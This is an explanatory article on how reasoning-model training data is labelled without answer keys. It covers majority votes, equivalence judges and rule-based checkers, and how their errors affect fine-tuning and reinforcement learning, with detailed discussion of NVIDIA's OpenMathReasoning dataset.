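# Labelling reasoning data without an answer key: equivalence judges, majority votes and their errors

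## How a solution is labelled when nobody has the answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Developers train these models on problems from mathematics, science and programming, and much of the training text consists of solutions written by another model or by the model being trained. These solutions are easy to produce, but many are wrong, so each one needs a label, correct or incorrect, before developers can use it for training.

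When a trusted answer exists, a program can easily label a solution by comparing its final answer with the answer key. Many useful problems have no key, and experts cannot readily supply one. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (2025) reports that advanced problems are expensive to write and annotate, and that olympiad-level mathematics takes even experts a long time.

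Internet forums are one large source of problems without an answer key. People post and discuss competition problems on the Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) site, and some threads never state a clear final answer. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, faced this difficulty when they turned AoPS threads into the dataset OpenMathReasoning. They also converted proof problems into questions whose answer is a value or an expression, because a program can't compare two proofs the way it compares two values. The forum thread answers the original problem, so the converted question starts without an answer.

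Even when a forum supplies an answer, developers may distrust it. Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Math*, had a model write 16 solutions to each forum problem and kept the forum's answer if at least one solution agreed with it. If all 16 disagreed, they replaced it with the solutions' most common answer. They inspected such replacements by hand and describe the discarded answers as typically noisy or incomplete. Under this rule, a wrong forum answer is kept if even one solution repeats the mistake.

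Other problems are written by models. In *R-Zero* (2025), a model called the Challenger writes problems at the edge of what a second model, the Solver, can do, and no person works out the answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) give a longer-term reason to do without an answer key: to surpass people, models will have to train on problems whose solutions people may not know.

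### The vote

When there is no answer key, developers usually take a vote among solutions. A reference answer is the answer a developer compares a solution with, whether it comes from a person, a source text or a vote. A reference answer that comes from a vote is a voted label, which many papers call a pseudo-label.

1. A model writes several solutions to the same problem, with some randomness in the choice of each word so that the solutions differ.
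2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution, for example the number after the words "The answer is".
3. Answers that mean the same go into one group, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count together.
4. The program counts the groups and takes the answer of the largest one as the reference.
5. Every solution's final answer goes through a comparison with that reference. Developers keep or reward the solutions that match.

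With $m$ solutions and final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the voted label is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two answers are equivalent and 0 if they are not. "Majority vote" is the customary name, though the winner needs only more votes than any other answer. An answer with four votes out of ten wins if the other six solutions scatter. Solutions without a readable answer usually have no vote, and Shafayat and colleagues drop a problem altogether if none of its solutions has one.

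*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A family orders a $10 appetizer and four main dishes at $20 each, then tips 20% of the total. Two sampled solutions reach $108, and a third, which leaves out the appetizer, reaches $96. With no answer key, the majority answer of $108 is used as the label, so the two solutions that reach it go into the training data and the third is discarded.

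Steps 3 and 5 both need a way to decide whether two answers are equivalent. A rule-based checker does this by parsing, normalising and computing. *Key-Point-Driven Data Synthesis with its Enhancement on Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), in which a model also wrote the questions, describes a vote that uses the algebra package sympy to count equivalent fractions and decimals as the same answer. The alternative is an equivalence judge, a language model that receives the problem and two final answers and labels the answers as equivalent or not. Moshkov and colleagues used the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for the comparison in step 5. A judge can handle notation that no programmer foresaw, but it makes mistakes of its own.

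Majority voting began as a way to improve a model's answers without further training. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed sampling many lines of reasoning and returning the most common answer, which they called self-consistency. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. They hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones are less likely to agree.

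The labelling procedure relies on the hypothesis that a model's most common answer is correct, which does not hold for every problem. If a model reaches the right answer in 30% of its attempts and one particular wrong answer in 50%, the vote will usually choose the wrong one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, in a test on 198 hard science problems, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for a small Qwen model and on 65.7% for a small Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly (from 0.342 to 0.369 for Qwen) because accuracy on a few problems improved a great deal.

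### Two levels of error

When a procedure reads only final answers, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct, even if its reasoning is faulty. *OpenMathInstruct-1* (2024) includes an example of a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed steps and passes answer matching.

Within that limit, two things can go wrong. A false positive is a wrong answer that the procedure accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. Two ratios summarise how often each happens. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the procedure accepts. If TP is the number of correct solutions accepted, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives, then

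$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

Suppose a procedure accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. If 600 of 1,000 solutions to fairly easy problems are correct, it accepts 540 of them and 20 of the 400 incorrect ones, so its precision is 540/560, or about 96%. If only 100 of 1,000 solutions to harder problems are correct, it accepts 90 correct and 45 incorrect ones. Recall is still 90%, but precision falls to two thirds. Precision measured on easy problems is therefore a poor guide to precision on hard ones, even if the procedure accepts correct and incorrect solutions at the same rates on both.

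False positives and false negatives can each arise because the reference answer is wrong, which is a label error, or because the judge is wrong about whether the solution's answer is equivalent to the reference. The table gives the outcome for each combination. It also applies when a rule-based checker replaces the judge.

| Reference answer | Judge's verdict on equivalence | A correct solution | An incorrect solution |
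|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Accepted | Rejected |
| Right | Wrong | Rejected: false negative from the judge | Accepted: false positive from the judge |
| Wrong | Right | Rejected: false negative from the label | Accepted if it has the same wrong answer as the label: false positive from the label. Otherwise rejected |
| Wrong | Wrong | Accepted, because two errors cancel | Rejected by luck if it has the same wrong answer as the label. Otherwise accepted: false positive from the judge |

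A wrong reference answer affects a whole problem. Even a faultless judge will reject every correct solution and accept only wrong ones, so precision and recall are both zero for that problem. A better judge cannot fix this, because the comparisons with the reference are already correct. Judge errors affect individual comparisons, although a judge that consistently misjudges some kind of answer will repeat the error wherever that kind appears.

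The two levels also interact, because the vote depends on judgements of equivalence. Suppose a problem's answer is one half, and of ten solutions, three end in 1/2, three in 0.5 and four in 0.4. Correct grouping gives one half six votes. If the checker treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, the correct votes are split and 0.4 wins with four. The mistake in comparing answers then causes label errors, even if the comparison in step 5 is perfect.

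How common label errors are depends heavily on the problems. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a human audit of 150 machine-written programming tasks, where a vote decides what output a program should give on each test. The auditors found the voted outputs correct for 87.3% of the tasks. Of the incorrect labels, 94% came from tasks that lacked a standard format for input and output and whose tests had empty expected outputs. A simple filter removes that pattern, so most of the errors were easy to fix once the audit had found them. Errors caused by mathematical difficulty are harder to filter out. The *R-Zero* system labels the Challenger's problems by majority vote over the Solver's own attempts, and VentureBeat reported that the accuracy of these labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third as the problems grew harder. Those percentages were measured against a stronger language model's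 answers, so any errors in its answers affect them.

### Filter or reward

Developers put the finished labels to work in supervised fine-tuning or in reinforcement learning, and the same error costs something different in each.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the text of given solutions, and only solutions whose answers match the label are kept in the dataset. Huang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions from PaLM-540B for each GSM8K training question, kept all that agreed with the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on them without consulting the answer key. With one solution per test question, the model's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, almost the level it had reached by majority vote before fine-tuning.

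Huang and colleagues knew that some of the answers chosen by vote were wrong, but they observed that the wrong ones on GSM8K tended to have fewer votes. The number of solutions kept for a problem equals the number of votes for the winning answer, so a wrong answer that wins with few votes adds little to the dataset. This does not help on problems where a wrong answer is popular.

A false negative does little harm in a filter, because it only removes one usable solution from the dataset. A false positive does more harm, because the model is trained on a wrong solution, but fine-tuning seems to tolerate a fair number of these. *OpenMathInstruct-2* reports experiments suggesting that a model can be robust to as much as 20% noise at large data scales, and concludes that simple answer matching suffices for selecting fine-tuning data. It is less clear that this tolerance extends to voted labels,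 whose errors cluster on particular problems and may repeat the same wrong answer many times.

Reinforcement learning uses the labels as rewards. The model in training, called the policy when treated as a probability distribution over responses, writes new solutions throughout the run. Each complete solution is called a rollout. Its reward is 1 if its answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not, and training makes rollouts with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable. A false negative therefore does more harm here than in a filter, because it trains the model to avoid a correct solution. The reference may be fixed in advance, or it may come from a new vote among the policy's own rollouts at each step, as in the experiments of Shafayat and colleagues.

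A widely used algorithm for this is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts (64 in DeepSeek's experiments), and these receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

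A positive advantage raises the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in the rollout, and a negative one lowers it. Training limits the size of each update and often penalizes drifting away from the original model. Some variants subtract the mean but skip the division.

A reward's effect on training depends on the other rewards in its group. If a share $p$ of the group earns a reward of 1, the formula gives each accepted rollout an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each rejected one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With 4 of 16 rollouts accepted, the accepted ones get about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. The fewer rollouts are accepted, the more each accepted one changes the model. If all rewards are equal, no rollout differs from the mean and the group provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a variant that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one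 incorrect rollout.

If a wrong answer wins the vote with five of eight rollouts and the other three are correct, each wrong rollout gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each correct one about −1.29. The algorithm therefore pushes every correct rollout down harder than it pushes any wrong one up. If no rollout in the group is correct, a trusted answer would give them all zero reward and leave the policy unchanged. A majority vote instead rewards the most common wrong answer, and the policy moves towards it unless the rollouts are unanimous.

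## OpenMathReasoning: most of 540,000 problems labelled by vote

In 2025 a team from the chip company NVIDIA won the second Progress Prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO-2), a Kaggle competition. Its model solved 34 of 50 unpublished problems of national-competition difficulty. NVIDIA released the training dataset from this work, OpenMathReasoning, under a licence that permits commercial use. The dataset has 540,000 problems from the AoPS forums, and about 65% of them have a reference answer chosen by vote.

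### From forum thread to question

Moshkov and colleagues started from 620,000 forum discussions. They left out the middle-school forum because its problems were too elementary to help in training. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the general-purpose model that later served as the equivalence judge, extracted 580,000 problems from the opening posts and flagged those that were proof problems, multiple-choice, yes-or-no or invalid. The team deleted the multiple-choice, yes-or-no and invalid problems, which left 550,000, and then removed those that closely resembled problems in public benchmarks.

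The paper gives no reason for deleting multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, but voting works poorly on them. A solution can reach the right option by luck, and wrong solutions often agree because there are few options. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong solutions give the same answer, so that answer wins whenever more than half of the solutions are wrong.

The validity check was lenient. Its prompt gave the share of valid problems as above 99% and made "valid" the default in doubtful cases. An ill-posed problem that passes has no right answer, but a vote will still produce a label for it.

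For problems that did not ask for a proof, the model then searched the thread for a final answer. It found one for 190,000 problems and none for 90,000. The accuracy of these extracted answers depends on the forum posts. In the worked example in the extraction prompt, the model accepts a poster's answer because no other post contradicts it.

| Type of problem | Number | Source of the reference answer |
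|---|---|---|
| Proof problem converted into an answer question | 260,000 | Vote |
| Other problem, no answer found in the thread | 90,000 | Vote |
| Other problem, answer found in the thread | 190,000 | Forum thread |

Almost half of the dataset therefore consists of converted proofs. Under the conversion prompt, the new problem must be equivalent to the original, be at least as hard, and have a numerical or symbolic answer. The prompt includes two worked examples, but neither converted question has a well-defined answer.

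One of them comes from a competition problem that asks for a proof that two equations have no solution in integers:

$$x^6+x^3+x^3y+y=147^{157}, \qquad x^3+x^3y+y^2+y+z^9=157^{147}.$$

The converted question asks for the sum of all possible values of $x$ without mentioning integers. The left side of the first equation equals $(x^3+1)(x^3+y)$, so for any real $x$ except −1 one can solve the first equation for $y$ and then the second for $z$. Infinitely many values of $x$ are therefore possible, and they have no sum. If the variables are meant to be integers, the equations have no solutions, so there are no values to add.

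The other converted question concerns triangles with corners $(0,0)$, $(b,b^2)$ and $(c,c^2)$, where $b$ and $c$ are whole numbers and $0<b<c$. It asks for the smallest $c$ that gives an area of exactly $(2^4)^2=256$. The area is $bc(c-b)/2$, so $bc(c-b)$ must be $512=2^9$. Then $b$, $c$ and $c-b$ must all be powers of two, which is only possible if $c=2b$. That gives $b^3=256$, but 256 is not the cube of a whole number, so no such triangle exists.

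The model had these two faulty examples to imitate, but they aren't enough to estimate how many of the 260,000 conversions are faulty. The documented pipeline also checks whether problems are valid before it converts the proofs, but not afterwards.

### The vote and the judge

Two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote up to 32 solutions per problem, each at most 16,384 tokens long. Harder problems with known answers received more solutions. The models wrote 5.2 million solutions in total, an average of fewer than ten per problem. The README of Nemo-Skills, the software NVIDIA used, lists 306,000 unique problems instead of 540,000, which would raise the average to about 17. By either count, many votes must have been based on far fewer than 32 solutions.

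When a problem had no forum answer, the team used the most common answer across all available solutions as the reference. NVIDIA's documentation page for OpenMathReasoning, *Dataset construction*, lists the stages in order: generate solutions, fill in the majority answer where none is known, run the judge, and filter.

The judge's prompt comes from *OpenMathInstruct-2*, the team's 2024 dataset. The judge must decide whether the predicted and expected answers are equivalent in the context of the problem, and give a short explanation followed by Yes or No. Six worked examples show what counts as equivalent. The order of factors or of listed solutions does not matter, 3/2 equals 1.5, and the letter of a multiple-choice option matches that option's content. A list that lacks a solution does not match the full list.

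The prompt also allows the judge to make only trivial simplifications. In one example, the expected answer is $12\sqrt{35}$ and the predicted answer is 71. The verdict of No is right, since $12\sqrt{35}$ is about 70.99, but the reason given is that the simplification is non-trivial. A judge that applies this reasoning generally will also reject correct answers in an unsimplified form. The rule increases false negatives but reduces false positives, which is a sensible trade-off in a filter for fine-tuning data.

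A symbolic checker can handle most answers without a language model, according to NVIDIA's *Math (natural language)*, a page on the current version of the software. The maths judge does not run if two answers match exactly or if the program cannot extract an answer. The code of early 2025 may have worked differently.

After judging, 3.2 million of the 5.2 million solutions remained. DeepSeek-R1 kept 2.7 million of its 4.2 million solutions, and QwQ-32B kept 0.5 million of its 1 million. Many of the labels used for judging came from a vote, so these shares don't measure the models' accuracy.

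### How many voted labels are wrong

Moshkov and colleagues report no error rate for the voted labels. They could have estimated one by running the vote on the 190,000 problems that had forum answers and counting disagreements. Mistakes in the forum answers would have made that estimate less accurate, and the error rate might be different for problems converted from proofs.

The nearest evidence of how often the vote fails is in the OpenMathReasoning paper's benchmark results. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write 64 solutions to each problem, then scored the majority answer against a trusted one. The problems came from two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), three rounds of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), and the text-only mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Subtracting each score from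 100% gives the share of problems on which the vote failed.

| Benchmark | Problems | DeepSeek-R1: vote wrong | QwQ-32B: vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| HMMT 2024–25 | 196 | 40.8% | 36.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, maths | 975 | 88.6% | 90.5% |

These figures come from better conditions than the dataset's, with more solutions per problem and twice the token limit. But many of the forum problems are easier than HMMT. The range is too wide to estimate the label error rate for OpenMathReasoning, but it suggests that a few per cent would be optimistic for the olympiad part. Pooling the two models' votes helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

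### Counting strings or counting answers

The benchmark figures hold only if the program counts votes properly, which depends on how it groups answers. Neither the paper nor the documentation page gives a rule for grouping the answers to OpenMathReasoning problems before the count. In the documented order, the vote comes before the judge, so the program cannot have used the judge's verdicts to merge different ways of writing the same answer.

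Developers face this choice in other published code. AReaL, a reinforcement-learning system from inclusionAI, has a voting function that by default cleans up each answer's text and counts identical strings. Users must switch on symbolic comparison. Cleaning removes differences in spacing or formatting, but $\sqrt{8}$ and $2\sqrt{2}$ remain different strings.

Suppose a problem has 32 solutions, of which 18 are correct and 14 share one wrong answer. The correct answer appears in three forms, found in 9, 7 and 2 solutions.

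- If the program counts strings, the wrong answer has 14 votes and the most common spelling of the right one has 9. The wrong answer becomes the label.
- If the program merges equivalent answers first, the right answer wins by 18 to 14.

Merging only the two most common spellings would also be enough, since 9 and 7 make 16. A program therefore needs to recognise only the common forms of the correct answer for it to win the vote. Wrong answers often have an advantage because a simple wrong number has one spelling, while a correct expression with roots and fractions may have several.

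Now suppose, again with invented rates, that the judge rejects 10% of answers equivalent to the reference and accepts 5% of the rest. The expected results for the 32 solutions are as follows.

| Label | Correct solutions kept | Wrong solutions kept | Wrong share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 18 × 0.90 = 16.2 | 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 | 0.7 / 16.9, about 4% |
| Wrong | 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 | 14 × 0.90 = 12.6 | 12.6 / 13.5, about 93% |

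The same judge, with the same error rates, produces nearly clean data in one case and almost entirely wrong data in the other. The problem is hard to detect from the amount of data, because the filter keeps about 17 solutions in the first case and 13 or 14 in the second.

A language model could also do the grouping, but comparing every pair among 32 answers takes 496 comparisons, while checking each answer against one reference takes 32. The model needs far fewer comparisons if a program first merges identical strings. The example has only four distinct strings, so six comparisons would be enough.

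### Merging answers that differ

A checker can also group answers that should stay separate. In another invented problem, the right answer is 100, and the checker treats numbers within 1% of each other as equal. Of 32 solutions, 13 reach 100, 10 reach 150 and 9 reach 151, perhaps because of an off-by-one slip on top of a larger mistake. If each number is counted separately, 100 wins with 13 votes. But the checker merges 150 and 151 into a group of 19, so a wrong answer becomes the label.

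If the right answer were 150 instead, the merged group would contain both right and wrong solutions. Either number could then become the reference, and if the same checker ran the final comparison, it would accept both.

Approximate matching also makes groups depend on the order of comparison. Under the 1% rule, 150 matches 151 and 151 matches 152, but 150 does not match 152. A program that compares each new answer with the first member of a group may therefore form different groups if the solutions arrive in a different order. Exact equivalence avoids this because two answers that equal a third also equal each other.

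Exact matching doesn't work for translations and summaries. Two good translations of a paragraph almost never match word for word, so each response would receive one vote. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, replaces matching with a degree of similarity. A small embedding model turns each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the responses are. The procedure has four steps.

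1. A model writes 64 responses to the same input.
2. A clustering algorithm groups responses with similar vectors, and only the largest cluster, $C$, stays in the vote.
3. Each response $a_j$ in the cluster receives a score based on its similarity to the others:

$$S(a_j)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{k\neq j}\text{sim}(a_j,a_k).$$

4. The responses with the highest and lowest scores become a preferred and a rejected example. Training then makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other, with a method called direct preference optimisation.

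The clustering step is there because stray responses distort the averages. Jiang and colleagues found that these responses could undermine the method, particularly with weaker models.

Semantic voting raised scores in nearly every setting across six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On German-to-English translation, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 16.4 to 20.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Training the same model on its own gradings gave 18.3, and training it to favour its most confident outputs gave 7.3. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, however, favouring confident outputs worked better than semantic voting on all four translation tasks.

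The most typical response gets the highest score, so an unusual but excellent translation would score lower than a more typical one. That may be tolerable when the aim is to steer a model away from its worst output. It would be a poor way to choose a reference answer in mathematics, where an embedding model may give 12 and −12 similar embeddings, though at most one of them can be correct if the question has a single solution.

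### What wrong labels do to fine-tuning

Labelling by vote at this scale goes back to *OpenMathInstruct-2*. Its 14 million question-solution pairs cover 607,000 questions. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct wrote about 592,000 of these questions by varying ones from GSM8K and MATH (a set of competition problems). The new questions had no answer key, so the majority answer among 32 solutions became the reference. About 11 million of the pairs (79%) depend on such a vote.

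The number of solutions per question in the final data also shows roughly how decisive the votes were. Out of 32 solutions, the easy questions modelled on GSM8K have about 29 on average, which is nearly all of them, and the harder questions modelled on MATH have about 17, little more than half.

Labels with few votes are presumably wrong more often, so the team tested whether discarding them would help. From an early batch of questions, they dropped every question whose winning answer had fewer than a minimum number of votes. They then fine-tuned a model on the rest and measured its accuracy on MATH problems held out from training.

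| Minimum votes out of 32 | Solutions left | Accuracy on held-out MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 381,000 | 50.1% |
| 8 | 339,000 | 49.2% |
| 16 | 254,000 | 44.4% |
| 24 | 160,000 | 42.0% |

Accuracy fell as the minimum rose, even though the labels presumably became cleaner, so the team set no minimum. The comparison does not isolate the effect of label quality, because a higher minimum also shrinks the dataset and removes the harder questions. Losing varied and difficult questions could explain much of the drop. In a separate experiment with a fixed 256,000 solutions, increasing the number of different questions from 1,000 to 6,500 raised accuracy by about 10 points. Even so, the questions with uncertain labels were worth keeping under these conditions.

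A more controlled experiment added wrong solutions on purpose. The questions came from the MATH training set, which has trusted answers, and the student was Llama-3.1-8B-Base. The team replaced 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the training solutions with bad ones. In one version, these were the teacher model's own attempts that had reached a wrong answer. In the other, they were correct solutions attached to unrelated questions. With at least 256,000 solutions, 20% of either kind made little or no difference, and the student still did well with 40% of mismatched pairs. The last result suggests that much of what the student learns from fine-tuning here is how to write out mathematics, which it can also learn from correct solutions to other questions.

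Removing flawed solutions was no more useful. Several automatic filters were used to find solutions that reached the right answer through faulty steps, and they removed between 6% and 12% of the data. Accuracy stayed between 43.0% and 43.8%, compared with 43.6% without a filter. However, the filters were imprecise, as only about 60% of the flagged solutions in a manual check of 20 were faulty.

Wrong voted labels may do more harm than these experiments suggest. The teacher made few mistakes on MATH, so most questions with wrong solutions in the mixture probably also had correct ones. A wrong voted label would have filtered out those correct solutions. If about 31% of the voted labels in OpenMathReasoning were wrong, 20% of all its problems would have a wrong label. The share of wrong solutions would probably be lower, because wrong answers tend to win with fewer votes.

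Moshkov and colleagues did not publish a comparison of the same model trained with and without the voted problems. They trained the competition model on 2.2 million solutions by DeepSeek-R1, without converted proofs. Their later 14-billion-parameter model, trained on the full dataset, averaged 63.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 57.9% for the competition model. The converted proofs evidently did not ruin the later model, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell whether the proofs helped or hurt.

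Two other uses of the labels in the project are more vulnerable to label errors than plain filtering is. The first is a second round of fine-tuning on hard problems, for which the team discarded every problem that Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct solved in more than 30% of 32 attempts. If a label is wrong and this model usually finds the right answer, its measured success rate is near zero and the problem looks hard. This kind of selection therefore tends to raise the share of mislabelled problems. Even so, the second round raised the majority-vote accuracy of the three smaller models by 1.2 to 3.1 points when they reasoned in text alone. When they could also run code, results barely changed or fell slightly, and the 32-billion-parameter model got somewhat worse.

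The other use is GenSelect, which trains a model to pick the best of several candidate solutions. The team assembled groups with at least one solution marked correct and one marked incorrect, had QwQ-32B choose from each group, and deleted the cases where it chose a solution marked incorrect. About 565,000 of a million choices remained. On a mislabelled problem, a choice is kept only if QwQ-32B picked a solution with the wrong answer, even if the group also contained a correct one. That example then trains the model to prefer the mistake, which does more direct harm than adding one more wrong solution to millions.

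### What NVIDIA changed afterwards

For its later dataset Nemotron-Math-v2, NVIDIA reused the AoPS problems but dropped all the converted proofs because the team "found them to be low quality", according to the dataset's page, *Dataset construction*. This removed 260,000 of the 350,000 problems with voted labels. Before any further filtering, the share of AoPS problems without a forum answer fell from about 65% to 32%.

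The new dataset adds problems from Math Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, two question-and-answer sites, again leaving out proof problems. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b writes 16 solutions per problem, eight with access to Python and eight without. If the forum supplied no answer, the most common of the 16 final answers becomes the reference. All the votes now come from one model, so there is no second model that makes different mistakes and might correct the first.

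Du and colleagues describe a rule under which the vote can replace an existing forum answer only if all 16 solutions disagree with it. The judge then compares every solution with the final reference again. This limits the damage from a wrong forum answer. If one solution in 16 repeats the forum's mistake and the other 15 are correct, an accurate judge keeps only the wrong one, so the dataset loses 15 good solutions and gains one bad one. There is no similar limit for a wrong voted answer, which is chosen because it is common and therefore brings more wrong solutions with it.

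## An audit of answer checkers on 8,000 responses

Once a problem has a reference answer, a checker or judge still has to compare every solution with it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately rule-based checkers and equivalence judges do this, then trained models on the resulting verdicts. (Huang, Gu and colleagues, who fine-tuned PaLM on majority answers, are a different group.) *From Accuracy to Robustness* took its problems from datasets with answer keys and treated every key as correct. The other tests in this section do the same, so we count every false positive and false negative below as an error by the checker or judge, not the label.

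The researchers drew 1,000 problems from each of four datasets used for reinforcement learning in mathematics: MATH, DeepscaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1. The responses, 2,000 per dataset and 8,000 in all, came from two Qwen models, one specialised in mathematics, and two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its output). GPT-4o compared each final answer with the key, without solving the problem, and the researchers used its verdicts as the standard for judging the answer checkers.

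To check that standard, two people then judged 1,000 responses, 200 from each dataset and 200 from a general science set called WebInstruct-Verified. Their agreement with GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a few of GPT-4o's verdicts must be wrong. These errors matter little for figures that cover all responses, but more for those that cover only difficult comparisons.

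### How often rules reject correct answers

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on solutions by the larger distilled model (32 billion parameters). The checker in Verl, a training framework, mostly compares strings. Those from Qwen-Math and Hugging Face parse mathematical notation and test whether two expressions are equal. All three had lower recall than precision, which was about 99% or higher on every dataset, so an answer that passes the rules is almost certainly right.

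| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% |

The paper's headline figure, an average recall of 86%, is for Verl's string matcher alone. The other two checkers average 92% and 93%, so switching from matching strings to parsing mathematics removes about half of the false negatives.

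Recall also fell as the solver got stronger. Hugging Face's checker recognised 92% of the correct answers from the two distilled reasoning models, and a larger share of those from the weaker Qwen models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to problems that only strong models solve, because the answers to these problems are often complicated expressions that the rules handle badly. False negatives could also increase within a single training run as the policy begins to solve such problems.

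Outside mathematics, the rules did much worse. On WebInstruct-Verified, which includes physics and finance, recall was 35% for Verl, 58% for Qwen-Math and 47% for Hugging Face.

### What the rules miss

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied the causes of these rejections in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 problems with answers. A distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters wrote four solutions to each problem, and a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier compared the answers. It rejected 226,000 responses that had a final answer in the expected format. Two language models then reviewed these rejections. Both considered the answer correct in 87,000 cases, or 38.5%, and the researchers counted only these as false negatives. In a manual check of 200 of them, 199 were correct.

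The paper's abstract applies this percentage to all the model's responses, which makes the checker look far worse than it was. Four solutions to each of 250,000 problems make about a million responses, so false negatives were less than 9% of the total. If nearly all the accepted answers were right, the checker's recall was around 90%, close to what Huang and colleagues found for similar programs.

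Xu and colleagues sorted the false negatives into seven classes. The pairs below are examples from their taxonomy.

| Class | Reference answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting and syntax | $18.8^\circ$ | 18.8 |
| Mathematical notation | $(-\infty,-5)$ | $k<-5$ |
| Equivalent expressions | $2^{-2/3}$ | $1/\sqrt[3]{4}$ |
| Numerical form | $600/7$ | 85.71 |
| Language and context | 16, 3, 1, 1 | w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1 |
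| Sets and lists | (1,2), (3,4) | {(1,2), (3,4)} |
| Choice of symbols | $\alpha$, $\beta$ | a, b |

Differences in language were the most common cause, followed by formatting and notation. The interval pair is a clear false negative because both answers describe all the numbers below −5, though only the second includes the variable. A program can convert one form into the other only if someone has written a rule for it.

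The pair with a missing unit is harder to judge. If the question asks for a number of degrees, 18.8 is correct. If it asks for an angle without naming a unit, 18.8 could mean radians, which would be a different angle. A checker given only the two answers can't determine which case applies.

The fraction and the decimal are not equal, because 600/7 is 85.714285… and 85.71 is rounded. A teacher might accept 85.71 in a word problem about money but not in an exercise that asks for an exact value. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, give the similar example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, whose equivalence can depend on the question and the scoring criterion. Their system writes rules for such conventions based on a checker's recurring mistakes. It adopts a rule only after replaying earlier cases to check that the change does not directly break any of them.

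Any measured false-negative rate therefore depends partly on how much rounding and missing context the annotators accept. A model's reported benchmark accuracy similarly depends on how the checker is configured, and *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) observes that papers almost never report the configuration.

### Adding a judge after the rules

A language model can handle many of these cases because it can read the question and convert between forms. Huang and colleagues tested several models as equivalence judges, but only on answers that Hugging Face's checker had not accepted. These answers are few and difficult, and only about 17% of them are correct, judging by the precision of random guessing, which roughly equals the share of correct answers in a set. The figures below are averages over the four datasets. Because they cover only these answers, they can't be compared with the figures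 for the rule-based checkers.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 17% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 84% | 51% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (fine-tuned as a judge) | 73% | 62% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia (fine-tuned as a judge) | 90% | 78% |
| general-verifier (fine-tuned as a judge) | 90% | 86% |

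The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, for example, found 59% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, and about a fifth of the answers it accepted were wrong. Models fine-tuned for judging generally did better, but some of the difference may come from the prompt, which included the question for the fine-tuned judges and only the two answers for the general-purpose ones.

Since the rules rarely accept a wrong answer, Huang and colleagues combined the two methods into a "hybrid verifier". The rules are applied to each answer first, and the judge checks only the answers they reject. The judge can therefore restore correct answers, but cannot remove a wrong answer that the rules have accepted.

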